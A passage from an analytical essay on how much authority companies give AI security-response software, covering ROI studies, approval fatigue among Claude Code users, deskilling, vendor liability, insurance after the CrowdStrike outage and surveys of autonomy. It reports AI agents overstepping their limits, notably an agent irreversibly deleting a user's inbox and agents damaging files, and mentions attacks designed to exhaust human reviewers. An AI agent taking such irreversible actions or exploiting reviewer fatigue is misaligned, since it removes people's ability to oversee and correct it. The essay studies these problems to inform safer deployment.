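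In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) modelled when language models pay for themselves in a security operations centre. Most configurations they tried lost money. For models accurate enough to trust, profit depends mainly on how much work they do without a person. When the inputs are fairly certain, full autonomy raises the justifiable investment in the most accurate models from about 10% of the centre's operating costs to 80–90%. Eliminating the cost of redoing the models' faulty work raises it only to 20%.

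Casoria and colleagues modelled the detection and analysis of incidents but left out critical incidents and the work of carrying out containment. An error in their model wastes some of an analyst's time, whereas a mistaken isolation can stop a business. Their result shows a strong incentive to automate analysis, but doesn't establish that containment without approval would save money. An executive could still take it as a reason to remove human approval everywhere.

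It is hard to find documented cases of companies cutting security staff because they expected automation to replace them. Crowley reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. Crowley also reports that the expected shift towards analysts with AI skills doesn't yet appear in hiring data.

Evidence from related jobs is mixed. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that large firms hired fewer junior software engineers after adopting AI, but found no clear change in other junior technical roles. Among managers surveyed for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 31.3% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring and 5.5% expected an increase, but the most common answer was "no effect".

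The premise's claim about staff cuts is therefore mostly a forecast. Because hiring freezes are common, a company is probably more likely to avoid creating night positions than to dismiss existing night staff. AAA Washington did roughly this when it bought Darktrace's software to cover its nights.

### Approval as a queue

Requests for approval form a queue, and managers can measure how long each one waits. Casoria and colleagues list several standard measures, including the average time before an analyst picks up an alert and the average time to finish analysing it. An analyst who suspects a mistake may need to find out whether a migration is under way, which takes longer than clicking "approve". The extra time makes the averages worse, and they don't record any outage the analyst prevents by checking.

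The number of incidents handled is still the most common measure. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 70% of respondents reported it, and it was also the one they used most often to set the budget. Crowley would prefer measures such as the time from detection to containment, how thoroughly staff removed the attacker, and how many incidents were avoidable. These would show more about a team's success against attackers, but none of them counts mistaken containment. A company that adopted only these measures would have even more reason to remove human approval.

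Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared the two arrangements in a simulated company.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people each day | 76 | 6 |

At 20 minutes per review, human approval takes about 25 hours of staff work a day and automatic response takes two. A manager who measured only speed and workload would choose automatic response, overlooking that it contained about half as many attacks and that two of its 16 daily actions were mistaken. These results come from one simulation with particular settings, so they don't show that automatic response generally misses more attacks.

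There is no direct evidence that managers have dropped approval to improve such numbers. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. The practitioners described strong competitive pressure to adopt language models, but most rejected the models for core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks. They wanted help with routine work such as writing reports, which a company can automate without giving software authority over its network.

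### Approval by habit

People who get many requests for approval may start granting them without reading them. The best data on this come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

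A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

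This directly measures $h$, the share of mistakes that a reviewer stops, which the original worked example set at 50%. If a security analyst stopped only 13.6%, the limit for acting alone at a precision of 0.99 would rise from \$3.97 million to about \$14.6 million.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of users specified which kinds of action an agent could take freely and which it had to ask about. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions the agents carried out that went too far.

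*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) attributes the problem to reviewers' limited attention. It compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. The routine requests in the second system use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, although most people expect that system to be safer. An attacker could exploit this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

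Some users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Growing trust could explain the difference, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them.

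In August 2026 Anthropic replaced requests for user approval with a software check by default on most individual and team plans. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so the testers' poor performance became an argument for removing human approval. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when users let it work longer, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

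### How far the coding figures apply to security

The coding figures apply best to analysts who answer many similar requests. The median team in Prophet Security's survey received about 100 alerts a day, enough for habits to form. But if a product isolates only 20 devices a year, its approver sees a request about once every 18 days. That approver is more likely to be unfamiliar with the decision than bored by it. An outside firm with 100 such customers would receive five or six requests a day.

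There are reasons to expect security staff to do better than the testers, who were working on someone else's project with nothing of their own at stake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also points out that people using an agent have to supervise it while pursuing their own goal, whereas judging alerts is an analyst's main job.

The security decision can be harder, though. Testers could see from the text that the command was dangerous, but the evidence that misled the software into a mistaken isolation may also mislead the analyst. A company should therefore treat the 13.6% figure as a reason to measure its own reviewers' performance, for example with planted mistakes, and not as an estimate of it.

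Claude Code users did look more closely at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans it presented for approval compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected plans for being unhelpful rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few important questions than to many small ones. Similarly, Microsoft recommended to the US government that systems refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people, a recommendation the Singapore Consensus cites. However, Microsoft's own attack disruption feature always acts without human approval.

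### When staff leave or lose practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that supervising automation can be hard because it leaves people the unusual cases but takes away the routine work that teaches them to handle those cases. The first supervisors learned by doing the job by hand. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her concern that automated systems are "riding on their skills", which later generations won't have, and applies it to people entering security work today.

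*Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study based on observing security operations centres, reports that analysts can forget how to use particular tools after they move to another role or centre, but treats investigative thinking as more durable. If the same holds when software takes over a task, a team could still recognise a mistaken isolation but become slow at containing an attack by hand. The observations are of people who changed jobs, so they are only indirect evidence about automation. They also do not show whether new analysts would develop investigative judgement if software did most of the investigating.

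A company can return most products to approval mode by changing a setting, but it also needs someone to answer the requests. Suppose it closes its night shift and then discovers that the software's precision is 0.80, not 0.99. If the software takes 20 actions a year, the company should expect four mistakes a year, or two during a six-month search for new staff. Recruiting may well take that long, since Crowley's respondents name a shortage of skilled staff as their biggest challenge. Former colleagues who know the network may also be hard to find, since 70% of analysts with less than five years' experience leave within three years, according to a figure cited by Casoria and colleagues.

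The company can still reduce the system's authority immediately. For example, it could stop the software from isolating servers but let it keep isolating laptops. That would prevent the most expensive mistakes, but attacks on servers would go uncontained until morning. Human approval is hard to restore, but narrowing the system's authority is much easier, provided the product's settings are specific enough.

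### Saving triage without giving up approval

Much of an analyst's work is triage, or deciding which alerts deserve attention. A company can automate a large part of it and still require approval for containment. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university's security operations centre, where two researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant. The assistant looks up addresses, searches logs, identifies the device's owner and drafts a report. It can only read data, and an analyst makes the final decision on every ticket.

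During the last four months, other analysts used the assistant voluntarily and reused its output in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time on each ticket, based on their own reports of how long manual work took. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts had spent most of that time copying information between systems and only a small fraction on judgement. The centre therefore saved considerable staff time without giving the software authority to change anything.

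Software that closes alerts by itself saves more labour but may miss attacks. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. A better design used fixed rules to send high-risk alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated environments, these rules sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts, and the model dismissed none of the remaining 25. In three new environments, it dismissed four attacks.

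Automating triage can still lead a company to drop human approval, because triage often justifies the cost of the night shift. Once software takes over triage, the company would be keeping a \$500,000 post just to handle 20 approval requests a year. It may then close the shift to save money and give the software authority over its servers without comparing the benefits and risks of doing so. The company could keep human approval for the few most disruptive actions at a much lower cost by having an engineer on call.

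### When nobody is awake

Many small organisations have no night shift to cut. QNET also had a small security team, and at such a company, requiring approval may leave an attack unchecked until someone arrives in the morning.

Suppose waiting from 3 a.m. until 8 a.m. costs \$200,000 if the attack is real. Even at a precision of 0.80, and assuming the morning engineer would catch every mistake, letting the system act alone is better unless a mistaken action costs more than \$800,000. Mistakenly isolating a laptop would cost far less than that. Mistakenly isolating the only server of a company that takes orders overnight might cost more, because with nobody awake to reverse the mistake, the outage would last until morning. An unstaffed night is a good reason to grant authority over narrow actions, but the company still has to work out the cost of broad ones.

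Automation may also improve supervision in companies that do have analysts. As Claude Code users gained experience, they approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is only modest evidence of better supervision, because 17% of interruptions happened when the agent was slow or doing too much, and Anthropic warns that the findings may not apply outside coding. An analyst also has little chance to interrupt an isolation that takes seconds.

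Better supervision of a response system would mostly happen before and after it acts. Analysts could record planned migrations, check a sample of isolations and adjust the limits. This work might also help a company keep its staff, since Crowley's respondents most often named meaningful work as the best way to retain people. But the company gets these benefits only if it keeps the analysts whose time the software has saved.

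## Who pays when an automated response is wrong

A company whose software isolates a healthy server can try to recover its losses from the vendor or an insurer. The fifth premise of the over-delegation argument is that other people bear part of the harm, which leaves the buyer with too little reason to prevent mistakes. Insurance might correct this if insurers charged more to companies that give their software risky levels of authority.

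### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update for Falcon, its endpoint protection software, that crashed millions of Windows machines at many companies at once. The update itself caused the crashes; Falcon had not detected a threat or chosen a countermeasure. But a faulty detection rule could do similar damage if customers everywhere had given the software authority to isolate servers.

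Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reports that Parametrix, a firm that models and insures such losses, estimated the outage's direct cost to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at \$5.4 billion. The average was \$44 million per company, ranging from \$6 million for manufacturers to \$143 million for airlines. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of the total.

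CyberCube, which models cyber risk, and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated the insured loss for the whole market. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) also quotes a higher estimate from Guidewire Cyence.

| Estimate by | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Parametrix (Fortune 500 only) | \$540 million to \$1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | \$400 million to \$1.5 billion |
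| Guy Carpenter | \$300 million to \$1 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | \$1 billion to \$3 billion |

These figures date from soon after the outage. A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that people in the industry considered the financial impact negligible, so the largest estimates were probably too high.

Insurance covered so little partly because large companies have high retentions, meaning they must bear a large amount of any loss before their cover begins. Many policies also had low limits compared with the losses. Cyber policies typically have a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours before the insurer starts paying for lost business, so a company that recovered within that period had no claim for it.

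The largest buyers therefore bore most of their own losses. This is evidence against the simplest version of the premise, that companies delegate carelessly because someone else will reimburse them.

### What the vendor owes

Software contracts usually limit what a vendor owes if its product fails. They cap the total, often at the fees the customer has paid, and exclude consequential losses, which can include sales lost while systems are down. Suppose a company pays \$100,000 for a product that causes an outage costing it \$5 million. If the contract caps liability at the fees paid, the company can recover at most 2% of its loss, and perhaps nothing if the whole \$5 million was lost sales.

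CrowdStrike's standard terms apply to every customer that hasn't negotiated its own agreement. A lawyer quoted in *CrowdStrike's Terms* (2024), a repost of a Business Insider article, said customers on those terms could expect no more than a refund of their fees. The lawyer added that airlines and hospital chains may have negotiated better terms.

Delta Air Lines is testing such limits on liability in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and says it lost \$550 million in revenue and extra expenses but saved \$50 million on fuel, according to the news site 2LT. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike says its 2022 contract with Delta limits liability and excludes consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any award in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of Delta's \$500 million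 net loss.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue much of its case against CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). One surviving claim is gross negligence, which is far more serious than ordinary carelessness. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and did not release it in stages. The gross negligence claim matters because courts often refuse to let a liability cap protect a grossly negligent party.

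In another surviving claim, computer trespass, Delta says CrowdStrike had no permission to install the update because Delta had opted out of automatic updates. If Delta won on this point, vendors would have a stronger reason to respect the permissions their customers set. But CRN also reports that the judge was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond the contract.

When CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence in discovery, and no court had decided whether the cap holds.

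### Why vendors cap their liability

A cap makes sense because a vendor that owed its customers their full losses could go bankrupt after one bad update, or would have to charge much more to guard against that risk. The \$5.4 billion the Fortune 500 lost is about a year of CrowdStrike's revenue at its early 2026 rate.

Customers also control much of the damage. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that United cancelled about 1,600 flights because of the same update, less than a quarter of Delta's total. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused their help. If vendors paid for all the damage, customers would have less reason to prepare for an outage.

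A vendor with little to lose has less reason to prevent mistakes. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts, the company had offered certain customers an "immaterial" amount in settlements, which its insurance would cover in full. Its accounts show about \$196 million in other costs from the outage up to April 2026, after insurance. These include legal fees, so they don't measure what customers received.

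CrowdStrike has kept growing since the outage. Its revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier, and it raised its full-year forecast in its next quarterly results. It might have grown faster without the outage, but customers clearly did not abandon it in large numbers.

### When a provider acts for the customer

A managed service adds another company to the chain. BT (2024), the British telecoms company, sells a service in which its security operations centre watches over customers' devices using CrowdStrike's software. The contract has three packages, which differ in how much authority the customer grants:

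| Package | What BT may do |
|---|---|
| MS1 | Recommend actions to the customer |
| MS2 | Take agreed actions automatically and ask for approval before any others |
| MS3 | The same as MS2, and also quarantine compromised devices automatically |

For MS2 and MS3, the customer signs a policy document listing the devices on which BT may act automatically. BT accepts no responsibility for the effect of an action on a device, or on the customer's wider network, unless the customer had told BT not to act on that device. If BT quarantines a billing server that the customer forgot to exempt, the customer therefore bears the loss. If the software itself causes a loss, the customer has to claim under its licence with CrowdStrike rather than from BT.

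This arrangement is partly sensible, because the customer knows which servers are critical and the clause gives it a strong reason to list them. But a list of devices doesn't help with a temporary danger, such as the migration in the 3 a.m. case, unless someone remembers to exempt the server beforehand. The clause also leaves BT with little financial reason to avoid mistakes on devices the customer has not exempted. Customers cannot change package during the contract, so a customer that regrets choosing MS3 would have to exempt devices to reduce BT's authority.

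### How much United's insurers paid

United had far better insurance than most companies, with up to \$200 million of cyber cover above a \$50 million retention. It puts its covered loss from the outage at \$113.7 million. Even if every insurer paid in full, United would still bear 44% of that loss because of the retention.

Eight insurers shared the cover in layers, and each layer applies once the loss exceeds the layers below it. United says seven of them paid their full limits. The eighth, Homesite, refused to pay \$5 million, and it and United sued each other in July 2026.

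Much of the dispute is over \$20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels, travel credits and other help for stranded passengers. United says the US Department of Transportation required these payments. Homesite calls them goodwill gestures that United made without its insurers' written consent. Whether the payments count toward the loss determines whether Homesite owes anything, because its layer begins at \$45 million above the retention. United's claimed loss above the retention is \$63.7 million with the passenger payments and \$43.2 million without them.

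Homesite also alleges that United had already recovered money from third parties and counted it towards the \$50 million retention instead of deducting it from the claim (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). If so, United bore less than 44% of its loss.

A buyer may also wait years for an insurance payout, so even an insured buyer still has good reason to avoid an outage. United submitted its claim 11 months after the outage, and ch-aviation reports that mediation failed in April 2026. Southwest Airlines sued another insurer in 2019 over a refused cyber claim and was still in court when it won a favourable ruling in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026).

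### What passengers could recover

Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, but some sued it over their delayed and cancelled flights. A Texas court dismissed the case. According to CrowdStrike, the court ruled that the federal Airline Deregulation Act bars such state-law claims even when the defendant isn't an airline. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

Passengers had more success with the airlines. United's \$20.4 million comes to about \$100 for each of its roughly 200,000 stranded passengers. A judge has let a class action against Delta over refunds proceed, but the US government closed its investigation of the airline, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

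According to United, the regulator's threat of \$75,000 penalties per violation made the airline pay for harm that passengers would otherwise have borne. This raises $s$, the buyer's share of the cost of a mistake. Online shoppers usually have no regulator to shift the cost this way, so the shop's share is probably lower.

The outage therefore supports the premise that others bear part of the harm. It doesn't show that buyers grant too much authority as a result, because passengers would also be stranded if ransomware spread while an approval request went unanswered.

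### How insurance changes the buyer's decision

Insurance can leave a buyer bearing more of one kind of loss than of the other. Let $r_D$ be the share of delay losses that the buyer still bears after insurance, and $r_C$ the share of mistake costs. A buyer who considers only its own losses lets the system act alone when

$$p\,r_D D + w > (1-p)\,h\,r_C C$$

The table uses the earlier worked example, with a precision of 0.99 and no losses to outsiders. Without insurance, the buyer's limit equals the safe limit.

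| What insurance pays | Buyer accepts mistakes costing up to |
|---|---|
| Nothing | \$3.97 million |
| 80% of delay losses | \$802,000 |
| 80% of mistake costs | \$19.85 million |
| 80% of both | \$4.01 million |

An insurance policy that covers ransomware but not mistaken isolations makes the buyer too cautious. The vendor warranties described earlier would have the same effect, except that they also require the customer to let the software act.

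The row that applies to a company depends on its policy. Guy Carpenter notes that insured losses from the outage depended partly on how many companies had bought "system failure" cover, which can pay for accidents as well as attacks. Even with this cover, a mistaken isolation may be harder to claim for than a faulty update, because an insurer could argue that the software didn't fail if it isolated a server as the customer had configured it to.

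High retentions make these effects much smaller. A company with United's \$50 million retention pays the full cost of almost any mistaken isolation itself. Insurance would affect its decision only if it feared a mistake on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage.

### How insurers could set a better price

An insurer can restrain delegation by charging more for risky authority, requiring approval for certain actions as a condition of cover, or excluding the resulting losses. Pricing is potentially the most precise of these tools, because the insurer can also charge less for authority that prevents losses.

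Suppose an insurer covers all of a company's losses from delays and mistakes. The company's software isolates 20 servers a year, and each mistake costs \$500,000. The other figures come from the worked example, where each delay costs \$20,000 if the attack is real, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes.

| Precision | Mistakes that approval prevents, per year | Delay losses that approval adds, per year | Fair price for acting alone |
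|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | \$50,000 | \$396,000 | \$346,000 lower |
| 0.80 | \$1 million | \$320,000 | \$680,000 higher |

An insurer that knew these figures would therefore encourage autonomy at one company and human approval at another. It can do this only if it has data on past losses, can see each customer's settings, and doesn't face all its losses at once.

Loss data is scarce because insurers seldom hear about small mistakes. If a company restores an isolated server in three hours, it usually has nothing to claim because the policy's waiting period hasn't ended. Vendors have more data but restrict what customers can share. CrowdStrike's standard terms, for example, forbid customers to publish performance data about its products. Li, an actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents are hard to price mainly because they leave a thin audit trail and don't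 always behave the same way in the same situation. Fixed rules are easier to price because an insurer can read them and test what they would do.

Settings are easier for an insurer to observe, and it could use a document like BT's signed list of devices. But a company can change its settings the day after it buys a policy, and Microsoft has itself changed its customers' default settings. An insurer that asks about settings only at the annual renewal could spend most of a year covering a level of authority that its premium did not account for.

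### Losses that happen together

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of a \$1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about \$10 million a year, and the chance of paying more than \$20 million is under 0.2%. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same product, and a single defect has a 1% chance a year of hitting all of them. The expected payment is still \$10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing \$1 billion.

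The CrowdStrike outage was this second kind of event. CyberCube thought it might be the largest single insured loss ever in standalone cyber insurance, but estimated its cost at only 3–10% of a year's premiums worldwide. The market could absorb that, and CyberCube was already modelling far worse scenarios.

*Four major US outages in five days and none was a cyberattack* (Wood, 2026) describes failures in November at Chase, United, Microsoft and the US aviation regulator. Law360's *Microsoft Outage Could Trigger New Biz Interruption Disputes* reports that experts expect up to \$500 million in insured losses from the Microsoft 365 outage alone. An insurer worried about such events would want to know how many of its customers have given authority over their servers to the same product. A customer that sets its permissions sensibly reduces its own risk but can do little about the risk that many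 customers fail at once.

Competition also limits what insurers can demand. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that cyber insurers were offering more cover at lower prices. A customer that dislikes one insurer's conditions on how much authority an automated response system can have can probably find another that doesn't impose them.

### The generative AI exclusions of 2026

The clearest change in insurance policies concerns AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements, or additions to a policy, for general liability insurance, which mainly covers claims that a business injured someone or damaged their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of them.

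| Endorsement | Harm excluded if it arises out of generative AI | Part of the cover affected |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | General liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | General liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy. Insurers can choose whether to add each of the three endorsements to a policy.

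According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the endorsements define generative AI as a system or model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. A language model that investigates alerts and isolates machines fits this definition, but a fixed rule that isolates any machine renaming 1,000 files a minute does not, because it isn't trained on data.

Darktrace's software is a harder case because it learns from data but blocks traffic instead of writing text. An insurer might argue that a block is a "response", although the word probably refers to a chatbot's answers. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* notes that courts traditionally interpret exclusions narrowly, which would favour the policyholder.

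The endorsements may also make little difference in most mistaken isolations. A shop whose server goes offline mainly loses income, and general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a company's own lost sales. The exclusions matter more where an isolation could injure someone or damage property, such as when software disconnects factory equipment.

### Broader exclusions

Some insurers have gone much further. In 2025 Berkley, a US insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. As Jones Day quotes it, the exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition would include Darktrace's software and probably most detection products that use machine learning. Simple fixed rules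 might fall outside it, because they infer little.

Suppose a cloud provider's software wrongly isolates the provider's servers. The provider may claim its lost income on its cyber policy, its customers may sue it for a professional error, and its shareholders may sue the directors. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover usually depends on the type of claim, not the technology involved. An absolute exclusion could remove cover for the customers' and shareholders' claims but not for the lost income.

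This would give the provider more reason to be careful, since it would have to pay those claims itself. But customers could end up worse off if it couldn't afford to pay.

But the exclusion doesn't depend on how much authority a system has. An agent that only drafts reports could trigger it, while a fixed rule with authority over every server might not. A company could therefore keep its coverage by replacing a cautious AI system with a crude rule that isolates machines without approval. Human oversight may not preserve coverage, because Lathrop GPM lists inadequate AI controls and failures of oversight among the claims that absolute exclusions rule out. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay whether the company reviewed every action or none.

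### How widely insurers use the exclusions

In April 2026, PropertyCasualty360 described the new AI exclusions as becoming widespread. Insurance Journal's July article supports a weaker claim. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, had seen more insurers file the ISO endorsements with state regulators. Filing allows insurers to use the forms but doesn't commit them to doing so. Joe Lam, who helped write the endorsements at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

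McMullin expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions quickly in most types of insurance, but also sees reasons for them to hesitate. Almost every business now uses AI, so a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive, and some insurers may prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium. Lam argues for exclusions because insurers might otherwise refuse to cover some businesses at all.

Fenwick describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover for AI risks so far, and it is also the type of policy most likely to pay for a mistaken isolation. But Fenwick warns that insurers can quietly narrow cover by changing definitions or application questions, so a company may not find out until it makes a claim.

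### Insurance for AI agents

Some insurers now offer policies or endorsements that expressly cover AI. Fenwick says these are at an early stage and not yet widely used. They make it clearer what is covered, but can also narrow coverage because some apply only to the situations they list.

A list of what an insurance policy covers could limit how much authority buyers give an agent if it specified the actions the agent may take. An insurer might cover an agent that isolates up to three laptops at a time but require approval before it touches a server. A list of harms, such as data leaks or wrong answers, would not have this effect because the coverage would be the same whether the agent had wide or narrow authority.

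Li describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read email and run commands on its user's machine, deleted the inbox of a research director at Meta. The deletion was immediate and irreversible, and it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. An insurer could reduce this risk without knowing a precise error rate by requiring approval for irreversible actions. The insurer would also know who was responsible because, as Li explains, the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner.

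The law firm Lathrop GPM advises companies to strengthen human oversight and approval of their AI before they renew their insurance. This advice doesn't show that insurers charge less for systems that need human approval before they act.

### Why cyber insurers may prefer automatic containment

A cyber insurer has its own reason to want customers to give response software more authority. Suppose a policy has an eight-hour waiting period. If the software mistakenly isolates an order server for six hours, the customer loses a morning's sales and the insurer pays nothing. If ransomware spreads while an approval request goes unanswered, the business may be down for weeks and the insurer may owe millions. The insurer could therefore gain from automatic containment even at a company that would be better off requiring approval. Its main reason for restraint would be the risk of a mistake that causes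 outages longer than the waiting period at many customers at once.

CrowdStrike offers a limited warranty to customers of Falcon Complete, its managed detection and response service, and has bought insurance against having to pay out. The warranty covers certain costs of a breach, so the insurer has a financial stake in whether the service stops attacks, and much less of one in whether it interrupts legitimate work. By January 2026, CrowdStrike had incurred no material costs from its warranties and indemnities, which could mean that few of these customers suffer breaches or that few breaches meet the warranty's conditions.

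Cyber insurers can act on this preference through application forms and discounts, neither of which can be inferred from the new AI exclusions. If a form asks only whether a company has response software, a company using Darktrace's human confirmation mode would give the same answer as one using its active mode. If it asks whether the software isolates devices automatically, a discount for answering yes would reward authority directly, and a company might switch off human approval to get it. A form would also have to ask about exempted servers, limits and tested ways of reversing an action to show whether the authority was safe.

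Claims data could justify a discount, but it can mislead in the same way as Microsoft's 40% figure. Companies that pay for managed detection and response probably also have better backups and more security staff, which would reduce their claims anyway. The data would also leave out mistaken isolations too short to claim for.

The AI exclusions therefore apply whenever AI is involved, regardless of how much authority it has. Cyber insurers have more reason to consider authority, but their incentives favour fast containment over avoiding short outages. Unless an insurer covers losses from both attacks and outages and checks what the software is allowed to do, its prices are unlikely to discourage buyers from giving the software too much authority and could encourage them to do so.

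## How much authority buyers grant and what has gone wrong

In surveys, most companies say they still require approval before their security software acts. This suggests that vendors, contracts and staff savings push authority up less strongly than the over-delegation argument implies.

### What companies say they allow

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Of these, 14% said AI could take some remediation actions, such as removing malware, without a person's approval. Another 70% said it could act only with approval.

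| Autonomy of AI in the security operations centre | Everyone | Security chiefs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can act independently | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Can act with approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| Plays no role | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

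In the same survey, 74% said they were limiting the AI's autonomy until it could explain its outputs better, although 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Better explanations would help a reviewer catch mistakes, but a company still wouldn't know from them how often the software is wrong. In the 3 a.m. case, the software could accurately report that it isolated the server because a process was renaming files in bulk, and isolating the server would still be a mistake.

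Darktrace claims that many customers switch to fully autonomous mode within weeks. The 14% figure is surprisingly low by comparison, though the respondents weren't necessarily Darktrace customers.

### Why security chiefs and analysts disagree

Security chiefs were twice as likely as threat analysts to report that AI acts alone. Darktrace suspects the chiefs are wrong. It thinks leaders tend to believe that their organisations have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners have a more realistic picture.

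Analysts may also miss some of what the software does. The software sends no request when an action needs no approval, and a chief may have agreed to a setting that the night analyst has never seen.

The rest of the table supports Darktrace's interpretation. Among analysts, 27% said AI only makes recommendations, compared with 5% of chiefs. Analysts would normally be the ones approving the AI's actions, so they are unlikely to overlook requests for approval. Some chiefs therefore probably overestimate what their software does. That could be dangerous in itself, because an executive who wrongly believes the software contains attacks on its own may see no need for staff at night.

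The evidence for this is limited. Darktrace doesn't say whether it compared chiefs and analysts from the same company, so part of the gap may reflect real differences between employers. Only about 120 respondents were analysts or had similar jobs, so the 9% represents about 11 people.

### Why other surveys give higher figures

Kai, which sells AI for finding and fixing security weaknesses, reports a much higher figure from a survey of 500 security chiefs in June 2026. THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* reports that 32% of the chiefs' organisations allow automated remediation without human approval. The higher figure doesn't mean that the share of companies letting software act alone more than doubled in eight months.

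The main difference is that Kai asked about software for vulnerability management, which means finding and fixing flaws before an attacker uses them. A typical fix is a software update, which a company can usually test beforehand and schedule for a quiet hour. It can do neither when it isolates a server during an attack, so it could sensibly automate its updates and still require approval for every isolation.

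The respondents also differed. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Kai's security chiefs all worked at companies with annual revenue of at least \$500 million, so the closest figure in Darktrace's survey is the 18% for chiefs. Kai seems to have asked which activities each company automates. If so, a company that automates only web browser updates would count towards the 32%. Darktrace's respondents had to choose one level for their whole security operations centre. SecurityInfoWatch also omits the words "without human approval" when it reports the 32%, and adds that more than 60% of respondents said automated actions and checks on fixes still required human intervention.

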